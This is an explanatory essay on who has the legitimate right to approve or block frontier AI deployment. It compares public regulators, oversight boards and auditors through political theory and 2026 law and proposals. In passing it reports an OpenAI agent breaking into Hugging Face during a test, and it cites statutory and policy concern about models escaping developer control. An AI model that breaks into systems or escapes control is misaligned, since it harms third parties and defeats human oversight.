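# Legitimacy and accountability of outside bodies with power over AI deployment

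## What the outside bodies are and how their authority is judged

A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable available at the time. The company that builds one usually decides for itself when to release it. Anthropic, OpenAI and their competitors make this decision under their own safety frameworks, which are policies that list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the protections they require before release. The companies can also change these frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic largely removed a commitment not to train or deploy models until adequate safeguards were in place, as a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board recounts in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026). Anthropic's chief scientist said that commitments by one company made little sense while its competitors pressed ahead.

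Developers have also held back voluntarily. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both cited such voluntary pauses when they called for stricter rules on 30 November, according to Grande's *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (2026).

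American law mostly leaves deployment decisions to developers. Under an executive order of June 2026, the federal government asks developers for voluntary access to their models but does not require them to seek approval before deployment, according to 杨, in *Anthropic CEO：政府应有权阻止、限制高风险新AI模型的部署* (2026). Some states have gone further, chiefly by requiring disclosure. California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam, in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise describes the three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bills in Congress would add powers to suspend or shut down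 dangerous systems, but none had passed as of November 2026.

In June 2026, a US government order forced two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants Congress to put this kind of power into law. Public agencies or licensed third parties would test the most advanced models, and training or deployment could be blocked under set conditions. Some lawmakers think even that is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

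An outside body is any person or institution, other than the developer's management, that takes part in deciding whether a model is deployed. It has binding authority if the developer must obey its decision. Otherwise, it gives advice, which the developer may ignore. Five kinds of body have this role or have been proposed for it.

| Kind of body | Who creates it | Who appoints its members | What it can order | An existing example |
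|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public regulator | A legislature, by statute | The government, often with the legislature's consent | Whatever the statute allows, up to withdrawal of a product | The European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act against general-purpose models |
| Independent trust or oversight board | The company it oversees | The company at first, later usually the body itself | Whatever its founding documents grant, such as choosing directors or reversing single decisions | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
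| Expert panel | A government, agency or company in need of advice | Whoever created it | Usually nothing: it advises | Advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration |
| Auditor | Private founders, sometimes under a state licence | Its own owners or board; the inspected company often hires it | Usually nothing: it reports or certifies, and a law may attach consequences | The accounting firms that audit listed companies |
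| International organisation | States, by treaty | Member governments | Whatever the treaty grants, mostly against states | The World Trade Organization |

The drug panels, the accounting firms and the trade body come from older fields, where their powers have had decades to become established. The powers in the fourth column also differ in how directly they affect a model. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, acts indirectly, using a special share to elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's board.

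### Power, belief and the right to decide

An agency that can have a model switched off has power over that model. Whether it has a right to that power is a separate question, and so is whether people believe it does. In ordinary use, "legitimacy" can refer to either the right or the belief, and people arguing about AI oversight slip between the two meanings.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the sociologist Max Weber considered a regime legitimate when the people living under it have faith in it, whether because it is old, because its leaders inspire them or because they trust its legality. Weber wanted to explain why some regimes last, and belief is the right thing to study for that purpose. Most philosophers instead use "legitimacy" to mean the right to rule. They distinguish a *de facto* authority, which claims that right and gets enough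 obedience to be effective, from a legitimate one, which has it. Here, legitimacy means the right to decide for others. If most people said in a survey that they trusted an AI safety agency, that would be evidence of belief, but the agency could still lack the right to decide for them.

People's beliefs still matter to legitimacy. The political theorist David Beetham objected to Weber that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, and that their believing it legitimate is not enough. Suppose someone believes that nobody should judge his own case, and then learns that a company picks and pays its own overseers. He has grounds for complaint even if he had trusted the overseers until then.

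Having the right to decide is also different from deciding well. John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate but unjust, and Philip Pettit that a state can impose a just order in an improper way and so lack legitimacy. The same distinction applies to AI. A properly authorised regulator may withdraw a harmless model, and a self-appointed group may correctly identify a dangerous one, so the quality of a decision does not settle who had the right to make it.

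Philosophers disagree about what does confer the right, and two classic answers favour different bodies. John Locke held that nobody can come under another's political power without consenting to it. Consent may be tacit, and it doesn't license everything, but on this view an expert whom nobody authorised has no authority, however good the expertise. Joseph Raz argues that an authority is justified if people comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment. A developer, for example, already has reason not to release a model that would help someone make a biological weapon. If an outside tester judges that risk more accurately than managers with revenue at stake, Raz's test gives the developer a reason to treat the tester's verdict as binding. Critics of expert rule have long called the danger in this guardianship,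 meaning rule by people chosen for their knowledge or virtue and not by the governed or their representatives.

Both answers apply to other bodies as well as states. *Legitimacy*, in the Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy, treats legitimacy as the basic standard for all forms of governance, including by states, international agencies and local municipalities.

### Three sources of legitimacy

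Political scientists have a more practical vocabulary, which they developed largely to debate the European Union, whose institutions also make binding decisions that are only loosely tied to elections. The first two terms come from a distinction that the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf drew in 1970. *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf 1998) explains the distinction through Abraham Lincoln's formula of government by the people and for the people.

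Input legitimacy, the "by" in "government by the people", is the principle that binding decisions should come from the expressed preferences of the people they bind. Those people then have a reason to obey, because the rule is in effect their own. A regulator claims input legitimacy through its democratic mandate, meaning authority that can be traced step by step to voters or their elected representatives. Voters choose a legislature, the legislature passes a statute, and the statute sets up the regulator and limits its powers.

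Output legitimacy means government for the people. Decisions should serve the common interest, and people have a reason to obey because government can deal with problems that they cannot solve individually, through the market or by voluntary cooperation. The remark by Anthropic's chief scientist describes such a problem. If each developer expects its rivals to carry on, none gains safety by stopping alone, and a body that can hold all of them back provides a collective restraint that none can achieve by itself. Scharpf's definition of output legitimacy also includes protection against the abuse of power, through constitutional rights, independent courts and other checks.

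Input and output legitimacy can conflict. Rule by consensus has strong input legitimacy because those who agreed to a decision have no grounds to complain about it, but when interests diverge, the search for agreement may prevent any effective decision. Majority rule gets decisions made, but it needs some other justification to the losing side. Scharpf thinks it presupposes a shared identity strong enough for the minority to trust the majority with its welfare.

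That condition is hardest to meet across borders. Scharpf's example is the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, whose interest rates could raise unemployment in France, where nobody had authorised the policy or would have. Similarly, a national order against an AI model may be properly authorised at home, but not by the foreign users who lose the model. The same is true of a national decision to allow the release of a dangerous model that affects people abroad.

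Some theorists reject output arguments outright because, they say, good performance shows that a body is desirable to have, not that it has a right to be obeyed. Raz's account is the best reply available, because it grounds a body's authority in its usefulness to those it directs. Even if this reply succeeds, it requires evidence that the body judges better than the people it overrules. For AI, that evidence will be slow to arrive, because when a body blocks a model, nobody can observe the harm the model would have done.

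Vivien Schmidt, a political scientist at Boston University, added a third source of legitimacy. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), she calls it "throughput", meaning the process of governing that comes between the preferences that go in and the policies that come out. She assesses it by five criteria: whether the procedures work, whether decision-makers are accountable, whether outsiders can see what is going on, whether a wide enough range of people is included, and whether the body is open to consultation with those who have an interest. A later article, *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (2019), connects input, throughput and output with political, procedural and performance legitimacy.

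Schmidt suggests that process differs from the other two because it can't make up for their absence. Good results may compensate for thin participation, or strong participation for mediocre results, but good process is unlikely to persuade the public to accept bad policy or a lack of say. Bad process can discredit everything else, since people who see corruption, bias or incompetence in how a decision was made stop trusting both the mandate behind it and the result. Her suggestion concerns public perceptions and comes from a theoretical article on the EU, so for AI it is a hypothesis, though a plausible one. In September 2026, for example, the White House had not published its framework for reviewing frontier models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies had seen a preview while open-source developers were largely left out. A coalition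 of left and right was asking for the text. Even if the framework's tests were excellent, a small developer would have cause to suspect that its bigger rivals had helped to shape them.

### What it takes to be accountable

Accountability is one of Schmidt's five criteria, but it needs its own definition because people use the word for almost anything good in government. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, separates two uses. The word can mean a virtue we praise in an official, or a mechanism through which somebody can call the official to account. We can check only the mechanism by looking at how an institution is set up.

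Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship with several necessary parts. Suppose an agency has withdrawn a model and a parliamentary committee summons the agency's director.

- **Actor and forum.** The agency is the actor, whose conduct is at issue. The committee is the forum, the party to whom the actor must answer. A court, an audit office or even a journalist can fill that role.
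- **Explanation.** The director must account for what the agency did and justify it. There has to be an obligation, though it may be informal. A director who is free to stay at home, or to send a press release, isn't accountable to the committee.
- **Judgment.** The committee can question the director, challenge the answers and reach a verdict, which may be favourable.
- **Consequence.** Something may follow for the agency or its director, such as a smaller budget, a reversed decision or a resignation.

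Scholars have disagreed about the last part. Some think that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of sanctions, because without it the actor is merely supplying information. He prefers the word "consequences" because "sanction" would leave out forums such as ombudsmen, who often cannot formally punish anyone but still obtain redress. Damage to a reputation also counts as a consequence. Publicity ruined the career of Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner who had to answer allegations of nepotism in court. Someone other than the forum may impose the consequence, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then pressures the minister.

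Two popular remedies, publishing documents and holding consultations, do not meet this demanding definition. Publication is a precondition of accountability, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone in particular will examine the documents and demand answers. Consultation takes place before the decision, while accountability in Bovens's sense concerns conduct that has already happened. An AI safety board that held public hearings and posted every report online would be open and inclusive, but it would still be unaccountable if nobody could then question its members or act on their answers.

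In Bovens's scheme, an outside body with a veto is both a forum and an actor. It is a forum for the developer, and Bovens expressly counts a forum's power to block or amend decisions among the consequences an actor may face. Towards everyone else it is an actor and needs a forum of its own. By contrast, Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, reserve "accountability" for what comes after the act and class vetoes as checks and balances, which prevent an abuse by requiring several institutions to agree. In their terms, the US president's veto is a check, while impeachment is accountability. Their distinction is worth keeping for AI because a body could have the power to approve a release without the power to punish a harmful one, or the reverse.

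### Those who gave the power and those who feel it

Bovens leaves open which forum power-holders should answer to. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, American political scientists, found that people who agreed on the need for accountability in world politics often misunderstood each other because they had different forums in mind. In their delegation model, power-holders answer to those who entrusted them with power, while in their participation model they answer to those whom their actions affect.

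Their main example is the World Bank. Governments created it, fund it and control its executive board, and when senior officials such as its former chief economist Joseph Stiglitz severely antagonised the US government, they had to resign. Under the delegation model, this is accountability working as it should. Yet the Bank has also declared that public institutions should be more accountable to poor people, whom its loans affect most. The poor and the US Treasury Secretary will sometimes want the Bank to do different things. Bank officials therefore call campaigning groups unaccountable because nobody appointed them, while the groups call the Bank unaccountable because it doesn't answer to the people who live with its decisions.

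Elections in a democracy satisfy both models of accountability, because the voters who grant power also live under it. These become two different groups when decisions cross borders or when a private company sets up its own overseer. A board set up by a company may have impeccable members and follow its founding documents faithfully without being accountable to anyone who uses the product.

The difficulty with participation is deciding who counts as affected. Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected were enough, anyone who buys petrol could claim a seat at OPEC, the oil producers' organisation. The group affected by frontier models could be larger still, because a serious accident could harm people who had never used one. Delegation makes it clear whom a body must answer to, but those who delegated the power may not care what happens to everyone else.

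The paper also lists seven ways in which power-holders in world politics are held to account in practice. Four depend heavily on delegation: superiors discipline subordinates, states supervise the organisations they created, funders withhold money, and courts enforce rules. The other three work through a form of participation: investors and customers leave, fellow organisations stop cooperating, or the wider public thinks less of the offender. A public regulator is exposed mainly to the first group, while a private auditor that no law governs is exposed mainly to the second. The customer who might leave such an auditor is often the company it inspects.

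### Why independence and accountability pull apart

An outside body can answer to too many forums, as the example of courts shows. If a minister could dismiss a judge for an unwelcome ruling, the judge would be highly accountable to the minister but of little use to anyone suing the government. Grant and Keohane describe judges as trustees, who receive their power from others but must use their discretion for the purposes of their office. Their duties include resisting the wishes of those who gave them power when the law requires it. An agent, by contrast, fails whenever it departs from what its principal wants.

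Complete independence is no better. A judge who gave no reasons, and whom nobody could remove or overrule, would be free from pressure but could also get away with being lazy, biased or corrupt.

Legal systems separate a decision from the judge who made it. A higher court can reverse the ruling, and the judge keeps the job. Judges are removed for misconduct, through a procedure that the losing party doesn't control. Written reasons let a higher court find the error and let the public tell an honest mistake from a corrupt one. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) recommends much the same for AI companies. Yoshino and Lemos are members of Meta's Oversight Board, so they are recommending something close to their own institution. They want overseers to have fixed, staggered terms and funding that the company can't revoke, to be removable only for cause,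 and to publish reasoned decisions. The one-year terms of Anthropic's trustees look short by that standard.

The separation reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it, because whoever hears appeals also needs to be independent, and so also needs someone to answer to. The bodies can be compared by asking five questions about the matters that the courts have had to settle.

1. **Who authorised it?** A statute, a treaty, a company charter and a contract give different people a say, and some of them give the public none.
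2. **Who can remove its members, and on what grounds?** If the developer can do it at will, the body isn't independent. If nobody can, one of the strongest consequences in Bovens's sense is missing.
3. **Must it give reasons?** Without them a forum has little to question, and a developer cannot tell what it would have to change.
4. **Who can overturn its decision?** It might be a court, a legislature or a company's shareholders, and it matters how fast they can act.
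5. **What happens to the body after a mistake?** It can err through wrongful approval, letting out a model that should have been held back, or through wrongful block, holding back or withdrawing one that should have been available. A body may suffer for one of these errors and never hear about the other.

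## The case for public regulators

A frontier model can harm people who never bought or used it and had no say in its release. If a company underestimates how much its model would help someone build a biological weapon, and someone uses it to carry out an attack, most of the dead will be neither customers nor shareholders of the company, and they could not have protected themselves by choosing another product. Supporters of public regulation conclude that institutions that the people exposed to such a risk can change should decide whether to take it.

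Better testing does not remove the need to decide how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a developer and its critics agree that a new model would speed up drug research and would also make a serious cyberattack slightly more likely. They still have to decide whether to accept the added risk for the sake of faster research, and expertise in machine learning does not entitle anyone to decide that for everyone else. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on federal oversight of frontier models, makes this weighing part of its legal standard, under which a developer's precautions are adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

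At present, developers weigh the risks and benefits of deployment themselves. When Anthropic withheld its model Mythos because of cybersecurity risks, Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, took it as a reminder that the public depends on the discretion of a few executives. A careful chief executive can leave or yield to competitive pressure, and the public has no vote on what happens next. Hatheway was just as critical of the review the White House was then considering, which intelligence agencies might run and the companies under review would help design. On this view, a reviewer's authority must come from a source that voters can influence, which being part of the government does not guarantee.

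Public bodies can also compel companies to act, which private testers cannot. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Rubio-Licht (2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who says that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, including a duty on companies to fix the faults testers find. A company can accept such a duty by contract and later renegotiate it, but a statute binds the company whether or not it agrees.

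### The chain from voter to official

A regulator's democratic mandate passes from voters to the official who orders a model off the market. Political scientists call this a chain of delegation, in which each link passes on some power and adds a means of controlling it.

The FRONTIER Act would also set a legal limit by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model only if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control. A Secretary who suspended a model because its answers embarrassed the president would break the law, and a court could rule so without deciding how AI should be governed.

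The legislature keeps some control after passing the statute. It votes on the agency's budget, and its committees can summon the agency's head to explain a decision. Other people can give their views when the agency writes detailed rules. The FRONTIER Act would have regulators follow the usual American procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft and accepts comments from anyone.

Accountability runs back along the same chain. The official answers to the head of the agency, who answers to a president or minister and to the legislature, and they answer to the voters. At each link, those being answered to act as the forum in Bovens's account of accountability, able to ask questions and impose consequences that range from an awkward hearing to a lost election.

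Legislative oversight of regulators is weaker than it looks on paper, because legislators usually know less about AI than the officials they supervise. Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment until it stopped funding the office in the mid-1990s. FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* describes a bill that would revive the office and require it to answer questions within two weeks, but the bill does not specify any funding. Without such advice, a committee can still hold hearings on a blocked model, but it may not be able to tell which answers are unreliable.

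### Why legislatures make agencies partly independent

Many regulators don't work directly under a minister, which the chain of delegation alone can't explain. The Italian political scientist Giandomenico Majone gave the best-known explanation in the 1990s. He argued that a government that can change its mind at any time has trouble getting anyone to believe its promises.

Majone took the idea of credible commitment from economists' work on inflation. A government promises to keep prices stable, but as an election approaches it is tempted to boost the economy by lowering interest rates. Businesses and unions expect this and raise prices and wages in advance, so the promise fails even if the government meant it. Giving control of interest rates to a central bank that ministers can't command makes the promise believable. Majone thought that regulation often needed to be delegated in the same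 way, because politicians think in terms of the next election and one majority can't bind its successors.

The problem could arise with AI. A government might announce that it will block any model that fails its safety tests. If a model from the country's leading developer then failed shortly before an election, just as a foreign rival was about to release a competing product, every minister would have a reason to make an exception. Developers who foresaw the exception would have less reason to spend money on passing. Ministers could also be tempted to treat a company unfairly if it had quarrelled with the government and its models came up for review. A regulator with a secure term of office has less to gain from giving in to either temptation.

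Security of tenure weakens a regulator's democratic mandate. If voters remove a government over its handling of AI but the old regulator stays in place, the election has changed less than they expected. Majone's answer was to restrict what independent agencies do. He argued that they should pursue narrow objectives set by the legislature, give reasons for their decisions and submit to judicial review. They should also stick to policies that aim to make everyone better off, and leave decisions that take from some people to benefit others to elected majorities.

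Blocking a model does not fit neatly into either category. Nearly everyone gains if the block prevents a pandemic, but it also sends business to the developer's competitors and takes a useful tool from people who would not have misused it. The FRONTIER Act would have officials compare benefits and risks that may fall on quite different people. By Majone's own standard, the legislature should decide how much risk is acceptable, and the independent agency should decide only whether a particular model exceeds that level.

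### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

American constitutional law now leaves little room for Majone's solution. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, without giving a cause, according to the ABA Journal. The commission enforces competition and consumer protection law, and its statute let a president remove members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Slaughter sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026.

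The Court held by six votes to three that the restriction was unconstitutional, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that because the Constitution vests executive power in a single president, anyone else who uses that power must answer to the president, who must be free to dismiss them. The majority counted writing rules that bind private parties, hearing cases against them and suing them in the government's name as uses of executive power.

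Chief Justice Roberts wrote, in a passage that Ballotpedia quotes, that officials remain accountable to the president, and the president to the people, only if the president can remove them. The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* (2026) observes that independent commissions had sat outside this chain of accountability for over a century. Justice Sotomayor pointed out in her dissent that the Constitution has no provision on removal and that Congress had been creating such commissions since 1887. She and Justice Gorsuch, who was in the majority, suggested that Congress might never have given these agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would control them.

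On the same day, however, the Court ruled for a Federal Reserve governor in *Trump v. Cook*. The Congressional Research Service reads that decision as upholding the governors' protection from removal because of the Federal Reserve's distinct historical tradition. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls it a narrow ruling that the administration had not let the governor argue her case. Neither reading helps a new AI regulator much, since it would have no such tradition.

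Congress could create an AI commission with members from both parties and fixed terms. If the commission could order models off the market, though, the president could very probably dismiss any member who refused to issue an order or insisted on one. Voters would at least know to blame the president, but developers would have to trust both the current administration and the next one.

Congress could also restrain the commission by requiring Senate confirmation, a quorum, or a majority large enough that at least one member from the other party had to agree. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules may stop an agency from acting quickly, or at all. Congress can also still have independent advisers. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes Roberts as accepting that Congress may establish independent agencies to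 assist with its own functions. A revived technology office could presumably test a model and tell Congress it was dangerous, but someone answerable to the president would then have to decide what to do.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union already has a statute in force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It does so through its AI Office, a department of the Commission rather than a separate agency. The most capable models may pose "systemic risk", meaning harm on a scale that affects the EU as a whole, so the Act also requires their developers to evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

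The Commission can begin an investigation by requesting documents and information from the developer. It can evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, perhaps after an alert from its scientific panel. The developer must provide access to the model, which can include source code. The Commission can then call on the developer to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk and, if necessary, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

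The Act uses the word "request" for these measures, but a company that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

An aviation regulator certifies an aircraft design before passengers fly in it, but a developer can release a model without the Commission's approval. The Commission's strongest power is therefore to have a model withdrawn after release. This works well enough if the model runs on the developer's own servers, but badly if people have already downloaded it.

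The developer has several chances to object. Before demanding a measure, the Commission can open a discussion in which the developer offers commitments, and it can make those commitments binding. Before imposing a fine, it must set out its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. The developer then has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and can appeal from there to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it, and cases often take more than a year, so a model that the Commission was wrong to withdraw could be obsolete by the time the developer won. The powers were only a few months old at the end of 2026, so the courts have had little time to show how closely they will examine the Commission's judgment of systemic risk.

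The European chain of delegation is long. Voters elect the European Parliament, national governments sit in the Council, and the two bodies together passed the AI Act in 2024. Parliament elects the Commission's president and can force the whole Commission to resign by a two-thirds vote, but it can't dismiss an individual commissioner or the head of the AI Office. The EU treaties also forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments. Majone would recognise this arrangement, which makes the Commission hard for any one government to pressure or any one electorate to remove.

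### American and British proposals

Amodei wants something closer to the aviation model. He published his proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in June 2026, two days before the government's letter about Fable 5 arrived. In it, he compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if their makers make mistakes. A government agency, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects, would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model or reverse its release if the results showed unacceptable risk.

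Amodei attaches two conditions to this power: it must cover only the four risks, and there must be protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The first condition provides some of that protection, since an official who dislikes a company's politics would have to find a biological or cyber risk to act on. But his list does not specify the further protections. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that the ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

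The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September 2026 for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A single regulator is easier to hold accountable because it can't tell a parliamentary committee that another regulator was responsible if a dangerous model is released.

The FRONTIER Act sets out in much more detail how to hold an official accountable. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four other members, two from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Most of the bill concerns published safety frameworks, incident reports and private auditors. Its emergency power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or even use inside the company.

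The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer should normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close to wait, provided he explains why in writing. The order lapses after 45 days at the latest. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, which must produce a decision within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary has to disclose the information he relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order.

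A final order needs a written finding that gives its factual basis and main reasons. The order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary must publish final orders, justify any redactions and send every order to congressional committees within three days. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, which can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk by any other route. After the order against Fable 5, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) had asked Congress for standards and a defined process of this kind.

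The bill does not try to give the regulator secure tenure. The president can fire the Secretary at will, and the Secretary must consult an Under Secretary for AI Security but can overrule him. That design should survive *Slaughter* because it relies on procedure, and the Supreme Court has never questioned procedures that Congress sets in general rules for agencies. It also leaves gaps, since the Secretary, or a hearing officer he chooses, judges objections to the Secretary's own provisional order. Courts can hear only constitutional claims against that order until a final one follows, so if the Secretary lets it lapse after 45 days, the developer may never get a ruling on whether he was right to issue it.

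Favouritism towards a company would be harder still to catch. The hearing and the appeal both begin with an order, so a Secretary who wanted to protect a friendly developer could avoid them by not issuing one. A licensed verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, which would at least leave a record, but the bill does not require the Secretary to act.

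OpenAI supported the bill by mid-September, according to a Politico report that Rubio-Licht cites. The main dispute has been over state law. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The Institute for Law & AI had said that Congress should not pass the earlier draft from which the bill grew, but that a version with narrower limits on state law and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but she had not published the text of her changes by the end of the month. Obernolte has not agreed to those changes, and she may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited in *November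 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### How much of a mandate do voters give?

Few people choose a member of Congress for their views on model evaluations. A voter picks one candidate, who has positions on taxes, abortion, immigration and many other issues. An official several steps removed from that vote then claims to act on the voter's authority when blocking a model, and critics can fairly question how much of that authority remains.

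AI was more prominent than usual in the November 2026 midterm elections. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% called the subject a "crucial or major factor".

That wording is too broad to settle the matter. Someone angry about the electricity bill from a nearby data centre would count towards the 56% even with no opinion on who should approve a model. Many voters probably had such a complaint. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that around 33 of roughly 45 local measures on data centres passed, mostly out of concern about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Crowell & Moring count over 40 successful measures, but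 the higher number is still evidence about planning disputes. A survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, cited by Hatheway, found that 54% of respondents worldwide were wary of AI. Wary people might want a government agency to decide, or a panel of scientists, or they might distrust both. To find out, a pollster would have to name the alternatives and ask who should make the final decision.

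The case for public regulators doesn't depend on a favourable poll, though. Hardly anyone votes on aircraft certification either, and few people think aviation regulators lack authority as a result. Voters who ignore a regulator for years can still turn on the people responsible for it when something goes wrong. Elections therefore give a regulator little instruction, but the threat of losing votes still helps hold it to account. Customers and bystanders have no comparable power over a company's board.

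The threat takes effect only after a mistake, so it is worth much less if the mistake kills a great many people. In the United States, it also takes more than one election to have its full effect. The midterms gave Democrats large majorities in both houses, and incoming committee chairs have promised investigations, but a Republican president can veto their bills and, after *Slaughter*, can probably dismiss the head of almost any agency they create.

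### Can statutes keep up with models?

Amodei concedes that legislation moves slowly, often for good reason, but warns that Congress can take several years to act, and in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Recent experience gives his warning some support. Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

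Legislators who act quickly can also write bills that fail to address the problem they are responding to. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill, a rival to the FRONTIER Act, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the most powerful AI systems to slow down or shut down. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing, but the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

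One remedy is to put less into the statute. The Foundation for American Innovation praises the FRONTIER Act for keeping detailed technical standards out of the law. Congress would decide what counts as a catastrophe and who may act to prevent one, and leave the tests to people who can revise them. Licensed private organisations would judge whether each of the largest developers has an adequate safety framework, and the Under Secretary would review the rules for those frameworks at least once a year.

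Even so, the bill applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the Under Secretary may raise that threshold but not lower it. If better methods let a developer build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the model would fall outside the law until Congress amended it.

Faster legislation would not help where nobody yet knows how to test for the danger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the most important duties in a proposed federal framework, including evaluations for severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist. Amodei supported only transparency laws in earlier years for a similar reason. Rules written before the risks were clear, he says, might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. He thinks the risks are now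 clear enough. If he is wrong, a regulator with the power to block models would have to use its own discretion where the statute calls for a test.

A legislature can, however, spend two years debating an emergency power that an official can then use in an afternoon. The FRONTIER Act creates such a power, and it gives the Secretary the most freedom in the first days after a provisional order, when he knows least about the model and the courts cannot yet intervene.

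## The case for independent trusts and oversight boards

The FRONTIER Act would give its emergency power to an official whom the president can dismiss. Supporters of independent trusts and oversight boards want overseers whom neither a president nor an investor can dismiss. The members would own no shares in the developer, so they would lose no money if a release were delayed, and they would not have to please voters or a minister. They could hold the company to its promises when no law requires it to keep them, or when officials use the law to reward friends and punish critics.

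Oversight boards are attractive partly because a company can set one up quickly, without waiting for a statute, and the board can revise its own procedures when models change. Yoshino and Lemos accept that legislation is necessary but, like Amodei, expect it to lag behind the technology.

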